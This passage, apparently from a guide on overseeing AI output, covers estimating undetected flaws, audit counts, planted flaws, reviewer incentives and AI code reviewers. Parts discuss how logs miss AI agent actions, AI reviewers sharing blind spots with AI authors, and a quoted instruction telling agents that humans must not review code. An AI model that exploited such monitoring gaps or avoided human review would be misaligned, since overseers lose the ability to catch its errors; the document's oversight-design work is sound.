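The reviewers agree on nearly all the easy flaws, so they appear to have found nearly everything. Kubat (1986), in *On the estimation of the number of undetected misprints*, proposed deciding when to stop rereading by estimating how many misprints remain. Here that rule would end the reviews too soon, because a third ten-minute review would find another 1.4 flaws on average.

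Further readings can make the error worse. In one of Tierney's examples, each reading catches 90% of misprints on average, but some misprints are harder to catch than others. After four readings, 22 times as many misprints remain as a model predicts if it assumes all are equally hard to catch. Tierney advised counting each kind of mistake separately, and the table shows why this helps. But the separate counts are small, so in about 19% of cases the two reviewers would find no hard flaws in common, and Pólya's estimate for those flaws would be undefined.

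More reviewers also help. Briand and colleagues tested several estimators on requirements documents with known flaws, which software professionals at NASA had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was accurate enough, and most estimates were too low. With four or five, the best estimators had a median error of 5% to 16%. These allowed for differences in difficulty. One of them, the jackknife, relies on the flaws that only one person found. In its simplest form,

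flaws left ≈ (reviewers − 1) / reviewers × flaws that exactly one reviewer found

For the report with 20 flaws, this gives 2.5 after two reviews, much closer than Pólya's estimate to the 3.7 that remain. After four reviews it gives 2.6 when only 1.4 remain, so it can also be too high.

No method can count flaws that almost nobody could find. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, show that estimates of the total become unreliable when many items are very hard to detect. They recommend estimating only the number of items that are easier to detect than a chosen threshold. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) instead estimates how likely users are to run into an undiscovered flaw. If users have run into flaws 200 times and six flaws have come up only once, at most about 3% (6 ÷ 200) of further encounters should involve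 a flaw that nobody has seen yet.

False alarms, by contrast, push overlap estimates up. If a fifth of the second reviewer's complaints are wrong and the first reviewer made none of the same mistakes, Pólya's estimate is 25% too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) shows the same arithmetic in a search for links between parts of a computer-checked proof. Someone should therefore confirm each flaw before counting it, and decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same flaw.

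Two AI reviewers are a poor substitute for two independent people. Kumar and colleagues found that their models mostly caught the same bugs, and that all five found nothing in 19 of 150 samples. Shared blind spots increase the overlap between the reviewers' findings, which makes the estimate of remaining flaws too low.

An overlap estimate may give no sign that any of this has gone wrong. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used overlaps between incomplete logs to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from all of them. In a simulation where the logs lost records independently, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true number. When losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the logs could never record, only 19% of the intervals contained it, although they were barely wider.

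### Use logs to find out why reviewers miss flaws

A useful log records which sources a reviewer opened, which tests they ran, and how long they spent on each. For every known miss, the firm can then check whether the reviewer opened the source that would have exposed the flaw. Lijo's log of look-ups showed which errors the AI reviewer had never looked for and which it had looked at and accepted. This distinction is less certain with people, because a person can open the right filing without comparing the figures.

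Review times alone reveal much less. In the drift diffusion model, these three reviewers take equally long on average.

| Drift rate | Distance between boundaries | Average decision time | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.76 | 71% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.76 | 99.8% |

The first has weak evidence and settles for little of it, while the third has strong evidence and demands more. Logs are more informative about some parts of the model than others:

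- **Quitting threshold.** The time reviewers spend on outputs where they find nothing shows when they give up, provided the log leaves out idle time.
- **Lapses.** Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the output give a minimum. Blatant planted flaws give a better estimate, because they also catch people who leave a file open and approve it unread.
- **Drift rate and decision threshold.** To separate these, a firm needs verdicts on outputs it knows to be sound or flawed as well as decision times, and more comparable decisions than reviews of long reports usually provide. Even then, doubling the drift rate, the noise and the distance between boundaries would leave every verdict and time unchanged, so researchers fix one of the three, usually the noise.
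- **Starting point.** A reviewer who expects few flaws can look much like one who needs little evidence to approve. Asking reviewers what error rate they expect helps to tell these apart.

Logs can also omit checks. In another of Theodoro's tests, an AI agent carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions through a tool that ran many actions at once, and the logs recorded each batch as a single call. The 95% intervals then contained the true number of actions only 76% of the time. If a reviewer runs one script to compare fifty figures, the log may likewise show only one check.

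### How many clean audits justify ending review

Routine review is no longer worthwhile once the AI's error rate is below the break-even rate, q†. To show that it is, a firm can audit outputs thoroughly and count how many in a row are clean. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k independent outputs are all clean is (1 − q)^k. For 95% confidence that q is below q†, this chance must be at most 5% when q equals q†:

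k ≥ ln 20 / [−ln(1 − q†)] ≈ 3 / q†

The short notes in the earlier example have a break-even rate of 0.85%, so Lijo's rule requires 352 clean audits for them. It would require 59 at a break-even rate of 5%, and nearly 3,000 at 0.1%.

The rule assumes that an audit finds every flaw. If flaws in the notes take 5 minutes to find on average, a 15-minute audit finds 95% of them, so the firm needs 371 clean audits instead of 352. The 371 audits would take about 93 hours, though the firm would have spent much of that time reviewing the notes anyway.

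A good model can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.3%, well below break-even, the chance that 352 notes in a row are clean is 35%. A firm that plans from the start to allow one flaw needs 558 audits. It can't switch to that plan after finding a flaw in the first 352, because a second chance to pass raises the risk of wrongly ending review from 5% to 7.6%.

Lijo's experiment with financial briefs shows how a firm that never does this count can pay for reviews it doesn't need. An automatic comparison with the filings confirmed that the drafting model made no errors in 140 briefs, so the AI review described earlier added time and cost without catching anything.

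The 140 clean briefs show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2.1%. A full check in this task became worthwhile only at 4.5%, so Lijo concludes that the firm could have skipped the review. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, and Lijo acknowledges that counting them as 140 independent audits is generous. If briefs from the same filings tended to be right or wrong together, they could be equivalent to as few as 20 independent audits, which would only show that the error rate is below 14%. Even an error rate below 2.1% would not justify ending review of the short notes, where a check becomes worthwhile at 0.85%.

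A run of clean audits is evidence about one model doing one kind of task. If the firm changes the model, the instructions or the source material, it has to start counting clean audits again. Suppose it certifies notes on domestic companies and then adds foreign ones, which make up a fifth of the new total. If 10% of the foreign notes contain a flaw, the overall error rate is at least 2%, more than twice the break-even rate.

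The firm may not notice such a change unless it keeps auditing a few outputs at random. If it audits one note in 20 and the error rate rises to 5%, it will find the first flaw after 400 notes on average, by which time about 20 flawed notes will have come through.

### Deciding how many human audits to buy

Wald's test lets a firm decide after each audit whether to accept the model, reject it or keep auditing. Suppose the firm wants to distinguish an acceptable error rate of 0.5% from an unacceptable 2%, with at most a 5% chance of either mistake. It can accept the model after 194 clean audits. Each flaw adds about 91 to the number of clean audits it needs, and three flaws in the first 80 or so audits would lead it to reject the model.

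*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends Wald's test to cases where an AI judge can do some of the auditing. At each step, the method uses the AI judge, a person, or the AI judge first and then a person if the AI's answer leaves enough doubt. It stops once the evidence is strong enough. In simulations, this cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the AI judge, whichever was cheaper. The savings were small when one of the two was clearly the better value. The method needs a sample judged by both people and the AI to establish how often the AI errs. It also assumes that people are always right, so a firm that has measured how often its own auditors miss flaws would have to adjust for those misses.

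Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, estimate the average human verdict instead of choosing between two error rates. Their method is more likely to send people an item when their verdict is hard to predict, but every item has some chance of an audit. It corrects for the uneven sampling, so an audited item that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be audited. The firm can check the confidence interval after every audit and stop once it is narrow enough, without making the interval less reliable.

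The method needed about 870 human verdicts to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. The best alternative method needed about 1,100. An interval that wide is useful for comparing chatbots but far too wide to show that an error rate is below 0.85%.

Choosing between reviewers can take far fewer audits, but it also reveals less. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two AI models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were correct. One reviewer corrected 98 errors but made 122 correct answers wrong, leaving 762 correct. The other corrected 93 errors and made 66 correct answers wrong, leaving 813 correct. The models' equal scores when answering alone did not predict that one would make the third model's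 answers worse.

An auditor can find the better of two procedures by checking only the outputs where their answers differ, and can stop once the remaining disagreements could not change the result. In a set of 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore, two procedures disagreed on five. Bui and Mai checked just those five and showed that the procedures were tied. They had to recompute all 48 to discover that each procedure had been right on eight.

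## How to change a review process so that people keep checking

Once a firm knows which flaws its reviewers miss, it can change how they work. Telling them to be careful is easy but not very effective. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much an instruction helps, though only for AI reviewers. Two older models found 12% of 145 known errors in manuscripts, and 22% when the prompt told them to verify the content.

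Other measures change different quantities in the models, so a measure that fixes one cause of missed flaws may do nothing for another.

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, tests, shorter outputs | Mean search time and drift rate | Experiments on people, with short tasks |
| Planted flaws with feedback | Believed error rate, and the reward for looking | Experiments on people searching images; theory for the reward |
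| Questions that require a check | Lapses | Indirect |
| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | Starting point | Indirect |
| Limits on sessions and volume | Lapses, and time per output | Mixed for sessions; arithmetic for volume |
| Sending people the riskiest outputs | Error rate among the outputs they see | Simulation |
| A second reviewer | When each reviewer stops | Theory |

### Making flaws quicker to find

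*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of helping people check an AI's answers. The 162 participants saw answers about three articles on threatened animals, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and the third saw an AI's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct.

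| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it and the 30% error rate. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so a manager who tracked only accuracy might have chosen the explanations because they were fastest. But people who read the explanations missed about three in five wrong answers. The paragraphs cut the time by 28% without that loss in error detection, probably because they gave readers evidence and let them judge the answer themselves.

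Paragraphs can leave out what the reader needs. When answers drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, though their lead over the paragraph group could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues also excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting material, so their results show how quickly people check with each kind of help, but not whether more people start checking when it is easier.

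Reviewers need sources to check AI outputs against, and better-worded justifications can't replace them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models on five benchmarks and found that more capable models gave more correct answers, but their justifications made errors no easier to detect. Rephrasing the justifications or adding statements of confidence didn't help. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that whether an AI tool is worth using also depends on the effort of checking its output. Full review is practical when checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as in copying fields from a form, but not when it takes nearly as much judgment as the original decision.

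Shortening an output helps more than splitting it. If a firm divides a twelve-section report into four short ones, reviewers still have twelve sections to check and may no longer notice contradictions between them. If the firm instead leaves out six sections that nobody needs, reviewers have six fewer to check, and any flaws in those sections are gone. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18% of developers had used or seen limits on the size of code changes, and 41% had seen teams expect authors to review their own work first. Developers ranked self-review among the two most helpful measures more often than any other. These rankings are opinions about what helped, not measurements of missed flaws.

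### Showing the AI's workings and its confidence

An AI system can also show how it reached its answer. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, students could see how the adviser had scored each vehicle and whether it had left out or miscalculated a factor such as rain.

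With these workings visible, students accepted 91% of correct advice, up from 86%, and decided about a second faster. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.81 to 2.15. But they rejected about as much wrong advice with the workings (73%) as without them (72%). The gain came from accepting more good advice, and their bias towards agreeing increased. A reviewer whose main job is to stop flaws would have worked faster but let through about as many flaws as before.

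About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60% sure. Seeing these ratings had no overall effect on accuracy, speed or trust. But students did use them. They rejected 74% of wrong advice when the adviser was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. In the drift diffusion model, the ratings seem to have moved the students' starting point from one mission to the next without adding evidence about the vehicles.

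### Planted flaws and feedback

Reviewers who rarely find flaws stop expecting to. Planting flaws gives them something to find, and feedback shows them what they missed. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and then shows screeners whether they caught them. This is easier in an airport than in an office, because the fake weapon exists only in the X-ray image, while someone has to remove a planted error from a report before it goes to a client.

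In visual search experiments by Becker and colleagues, known targets reduced misses. Balanced feedback similarly reduced misses among people labelling cancerous cells. Nobody has shown how large the effect would be when people review long reports.

Planting can also make people check too much. In the short-note example, reviewers who know that 1% of notes contain a flaw should spend 0.8 minutes on each note. If the firm plants flaws in another 4% and reviewers treat these as real, they will spend 8.9 minutes. Escapes fall from 0.85% to 0.17%, but by Lijo's formula the firm has a net loss of about four minutes per note. Planting improves the balance between review time and escapes when reviewers underestimate the error rate, so a firm should first ask them to estimate it.

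### Why better AI weakens the reward for checking

Planted flaws can also fix a problem with paying reviewers for accurate results, which is that getting them to check costs more and more as the AI improves. Bastani and Cachon described this in 2025 as a "human-AI contracting paradox". *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalised the result and proposed a remedy.

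Let q be the AI's error rate and e the reviewer's effort on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, e is also the chance that the reviewer corrects an AI error. Suppose that effort costs the reviewer the equivalent of 10e² dollars per report, so a full check is a $10 burden. If the firm pays R dollars for each report that ends up correct, the reviewer's expected gain is

R [1 − q(1 − e)] − 10e²

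which is highest when e = qR/20. A reviewer who does nothing still gets paid for every report the AI got right. As q falls, effort changes the outcome less often, so the firm has to raise R to keep it worthwhile.

Now suppose the firm plants a flaw in a share ρ of reports and pays a bonus b for each planted flaw the reviewer corrects. The reviewer's best effort becomes e = ρb/20, which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. More generally, reviewers raise their effort until the cost of a little more effort equals ρ times the value of the bonus times the extra chance of catching a flaw. The table shows what it takes to get an effort of 0.8 when 5% of reports contain a planted flaw.

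| AI's error rate | Pay needed per correct report | Bonus needed per planted flaw corrected | Average bonus per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $160 | $320 | $12.80 |
| 1% | $1,600 | $320 | $12.80 |
| 0.1% | $16,000 | $320 | $12.80 |

Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment based only on whether final outputs are correct, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of reviewer effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate, q, approaches zero. When pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and reviewers are indifferent to risk, it grows at least in proportion to 1/q.

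The proof assumes that the firm can't fine reviewers. At a 1% error rate, a $1,600 fine for each missed flaw would give them the same incentive to check, but few employers could collect it. The proof also doesn't cover a bounty on real flaws, because that payment depends on what the reviewer changed as well as whether the final report is correct. A $1,600 bounty would average the same $12.80 per report, but the reviewer would earn it only once in 125 reports, compared with once in 25 for the planted-flaw bonus.

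Paying reviewers a bonus for finding planted flaws has been tried only on simulated workers. It works only if reviewers can't tell planted flaws from real ones without doing the check. If every planted flaw is a wrong figure, reviewers can earn the bonus by checking the figures and ignoring the argument. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which avoids artificial-looking flaws but requires a stock of known mistakes.

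### Questions, first judgments and limits

Some reviewers approve outputs without opening them. A firm can make this harder by asking them a question they can't answer without checking, such as what revenue figure appears in the original filing or which test fails when a line of code is removed. Cleo, the reviewer in the first section who left half of her outputs unread, caught 15 of 40 flaws. If such questions made her read every output as carefully as the half she did read, she would catch 30.

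Answering a one-minute question on each note would take two hours for a reviewer with 120 notes a day. Reviewers may also answer the question and check nothing else, copy the figure without comparing it with the draft, or ask an AI for the answer. Varying the question makes it harder to prepare for, but still ensures only the check that the question covers.

Asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the AI's verdict should keep the verdict from influencing their initial view. The results from Irons and colleagues are consistent with this, since people caught far more errors when given paragraphs than when given an explanation that took a side. But everyone in that experiment saw the AI's answer from the start, so it didn't directly test the effect of asking for a judgment first.

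Judging first can also make people stubborn. In the disagreements that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had already given an answer usually kept it even when the AI was right. Judging first suits ratings and yes-or-no decisions. A person can't judge an AI-written report before seeing it, but the firm can hide an AI reviewer's "no problems found" until the person has finished checking the report.

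Limiting session length would do little about misses that occur from the beginning of a session, as most did in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. With shorter sessions, reviewers also spend more time switching between tasks.

A limit on volume helps more because it gives reviewers more time for each output. But the firm has to decide whether outputs above the limit should wait, go out unread or never be written. If they go out unread, the limit may increase the total number of errors that get through.

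### Choosing what people review

When reviewers can't read everything properly, they can spend most of their time on the riskiest outputs. If 2% of all outputs are flawed and the riskiest fifth contains half of the flaws, then 5% of the outputs in that fifth are flawed. Reviewers who focus there will find more flaws per minute. They should also be less likely to overlook flaws, because people tend to miss flaws that are rare.

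AI can help choose which cases people check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the main US food assistance programme. Review guided only by risk cost 2.8 times as much as review guided by both risk and AI flags when human checks succeeded 80% of the time, and 2.5 times as much when they succeeded 90% of the time. People in the combined process could also correct errors that the AI could not detect.

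If reviewers read only the outputs with high risk scores, they will miss the flaws in any output wrongly scored as safe, and nobody will find out that the scores are poor. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the low-scoring outputs, as thoroughly as they check the risky ones. These checks are meant to test the scores and will usually find few flaws, so a manager who judges them by the flaws they find will be tempted to stop them.

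### Why two reviewers may check no more than one

A second reviewer may not double the protection, because each reviewer may rely on the other. The proofreading model that Kim and colleagues use shows how much this matters. In the earlier example of a text with five misprints on average, one proofreader should stop after five readings, leaving 0.16 misprints.

Kim and colleagues leave free-riding out of their analysis, but it follows from the same stopping condition. If a colleague will read the text m times afterwards, my nth reading is worth making only if a misprint it catches would probably have survived those later readings too. I should therefore stop at the first n for which

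λ p (1 − p)^(n + m) ≤ cost of a reading ÷ cost of a missed misprint

This condition limits our total number of readings, n + m, to five. If I expect two readings from my colleague, I should make three, and the text is no cleaner than if one person had proofread it. If each of us wrongly expects five readings from the other, neither of us reads it and all five misprints remain. If each of us treats a missed misprint as only half as bad, we stop after four readings in total and leave 0.31 misprints, twice as many as one fully responsible proofreader would leave.

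Kim and colleagues study a committee that votes on whether to read again. A majority can stop too soon or too late because members lose different amounts from each reading and each missed misprint. In their two examples, the stopping point is off by one reading, which raises the committee's total loss by only about 1%, but free-riding, where members leave the checking to others, could do much more damage.

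A second reviewer is worth having when they can catch errors the first can't, for example when one knows the law and the other knows accounting. Giving each a separate checklist makes it harder for either to leave the work to the other. A firm can also send a random share of outputs for a second review without telling the first reviewer which ones.

### Should automated checks replace human review?

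Software teams disagree about whether people should keep reviewing every change. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from Debian, an operating system project, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every change.

Many developers want to leave small defects to AI and have people review design and intent. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviews had already moved towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found a similar division of labour in 278,790 review conversations. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked for explanations, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. People may be passing on less knowledge than before,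 since 62% of developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said review felt less like a chance to mentor, and 19% disagreed.

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) that people should stop inspecting every change. They would instead discuss the design before anyone writes the code, and learn from each other by working in pairs. Software would check formatting, known security problems and anything else that has a definite test. People would review only exceptions, such as changes to the architecture or to a sensitive security boundary. Laycock was answering Brian Houck of the software company DX, who worries that teams would lose their shared understanding of the code if review were automated. She shares the worry but thinks mandatory review does little to prevent that loss.

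Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, warn that an AI reviewer may misread a claim in the same way as the AI author and therefore agree with it. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 45% of flaws. Adding a similar reviewer would reduce this to about 20% if their misses were independent, but would change nothing if they missed the same flaws. Eigner and colleagues want software to do most of the checking of AI-produced research. A person would state the claims beforehand, review how the software interpreted them, rule on every mismatch, and confirm doubtful entries in the record of who did what. They have shown the process on only two claims.

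In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how much current AI reviewers catch. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. The strongest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model at any setting accepted fewer. Across all settings, the models rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

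These cases were deliberately difficult, and two of the three researchers are from a company whose product uses AI review. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, it is also debatable whether the original request required what the failing test checked. Without those 32, the benefit of higher effort was no longer clear. This supports keeping people responsible for checking intent, because checking the code cannot settle what the requester wanted.

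The case for automation is strongest where people barely review at all, as with permission prompts. In that setting, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands. The case is weaker where a flaw depends on what the owner wanted. Requiring people to read every line is hard to defend as a general rule, but a firm that drops this requirement needs to discuss intent earlier in the process. Laycock's proposal fails if the team skips that discussion.

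### Forty reports and twenty hours

Suppose a team receives 40 AI-written reports a week and has 20 hours to review them. Each report has twelve sections, and 30% of reports contain one flaw, which is equally likely to be in any section. As in the earlier examples, a reviewer checking the flawed section takes five minutes on average to find the flaw, fixing it takes 10 minutes, and a flaw that the reviewer misses adds 600 minutes of later work.

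The mean search time is 60 minutes when the search is spread over the whole report. By Lijo's formula, the team should spend 65 minutes on each report, or 43 hours a week, but it has only 30 minutes for each. Another hour of review would save about 1.8 hours of later work. If the team can't get more hours, it has several options.

| Plan | Flawed reports caught | Flawed reports that go out |
|---|---|---|
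| 30 minutes available for each, but reviewers stop after 15 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| 60 minutes on each of 20 reports chosen at random | 3.8 | 8.2 |
| 30 minutes on each | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Two reviewers, 15 minutes each | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| 51 minutes on each of the 20 riskier reports, 9 on each of the others | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 30 minutes on each, with relevant source passages | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| AI review first, then people | 9.0 | 3.0 |
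| Reports half as long, 30 minutes on each | 3.8 | 2.2 |

The risk-based plan assumes that the riskier half contains two thirds of the flawed reports. The gain is small, so the team would need a much better risk score before relying on this plan. The plan with source passages assumes the 28% saving in search time that Irons and colleagues found. Halving the reports leaves six flawed ones a week instead of twelve, assuming that the dropped sections were as likely to contain flaws as the rest and that nobody needed them.

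The AI plan assumes that the AI reviewer catches 55% of flawed reports and flags 9% of sound ones, roughly as Opus did with code at high effort. It also assumes that people need ten minutes to deal with each flag. If the flaws the AI misses take people twice as long to find as the others, 4.0 flawed reports go out instead of 3.0. If people approve every unflagged report unread, 5.4 go out, which is still fewer than when people spend 30 minutes on each report without AI. But nobody has shown that the figures for code apply to reports, and AI reviewers have been especially poor at noticing missing content.

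The team should therefore begin by shortening the reports and supplying the source passages. Together, these changes reduce the mean search time to about 22 minutes and the best checking time to about 30, so 20 hours is almost exactly enough. The team can set aside two of those hours for thorough audits of randomly chosen reports, which leaves 27 minutes per report. About 1.7 flawed reports would then go out each week, compared with 7.3 when reviewers spent 30 minutes on each of the original reports.

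The team should also plant a flaw in two reports a week. After ten weeks, reviewers should have found about 14 of the 20 flaws. If they have found only six, the team can use a log of which sources they opened to help determine whether they stopped early or looked in the right place and missed the flaw. The team can also run an AI reviewer on the same reports and add it to the process if it catches planted flaws that people miss.
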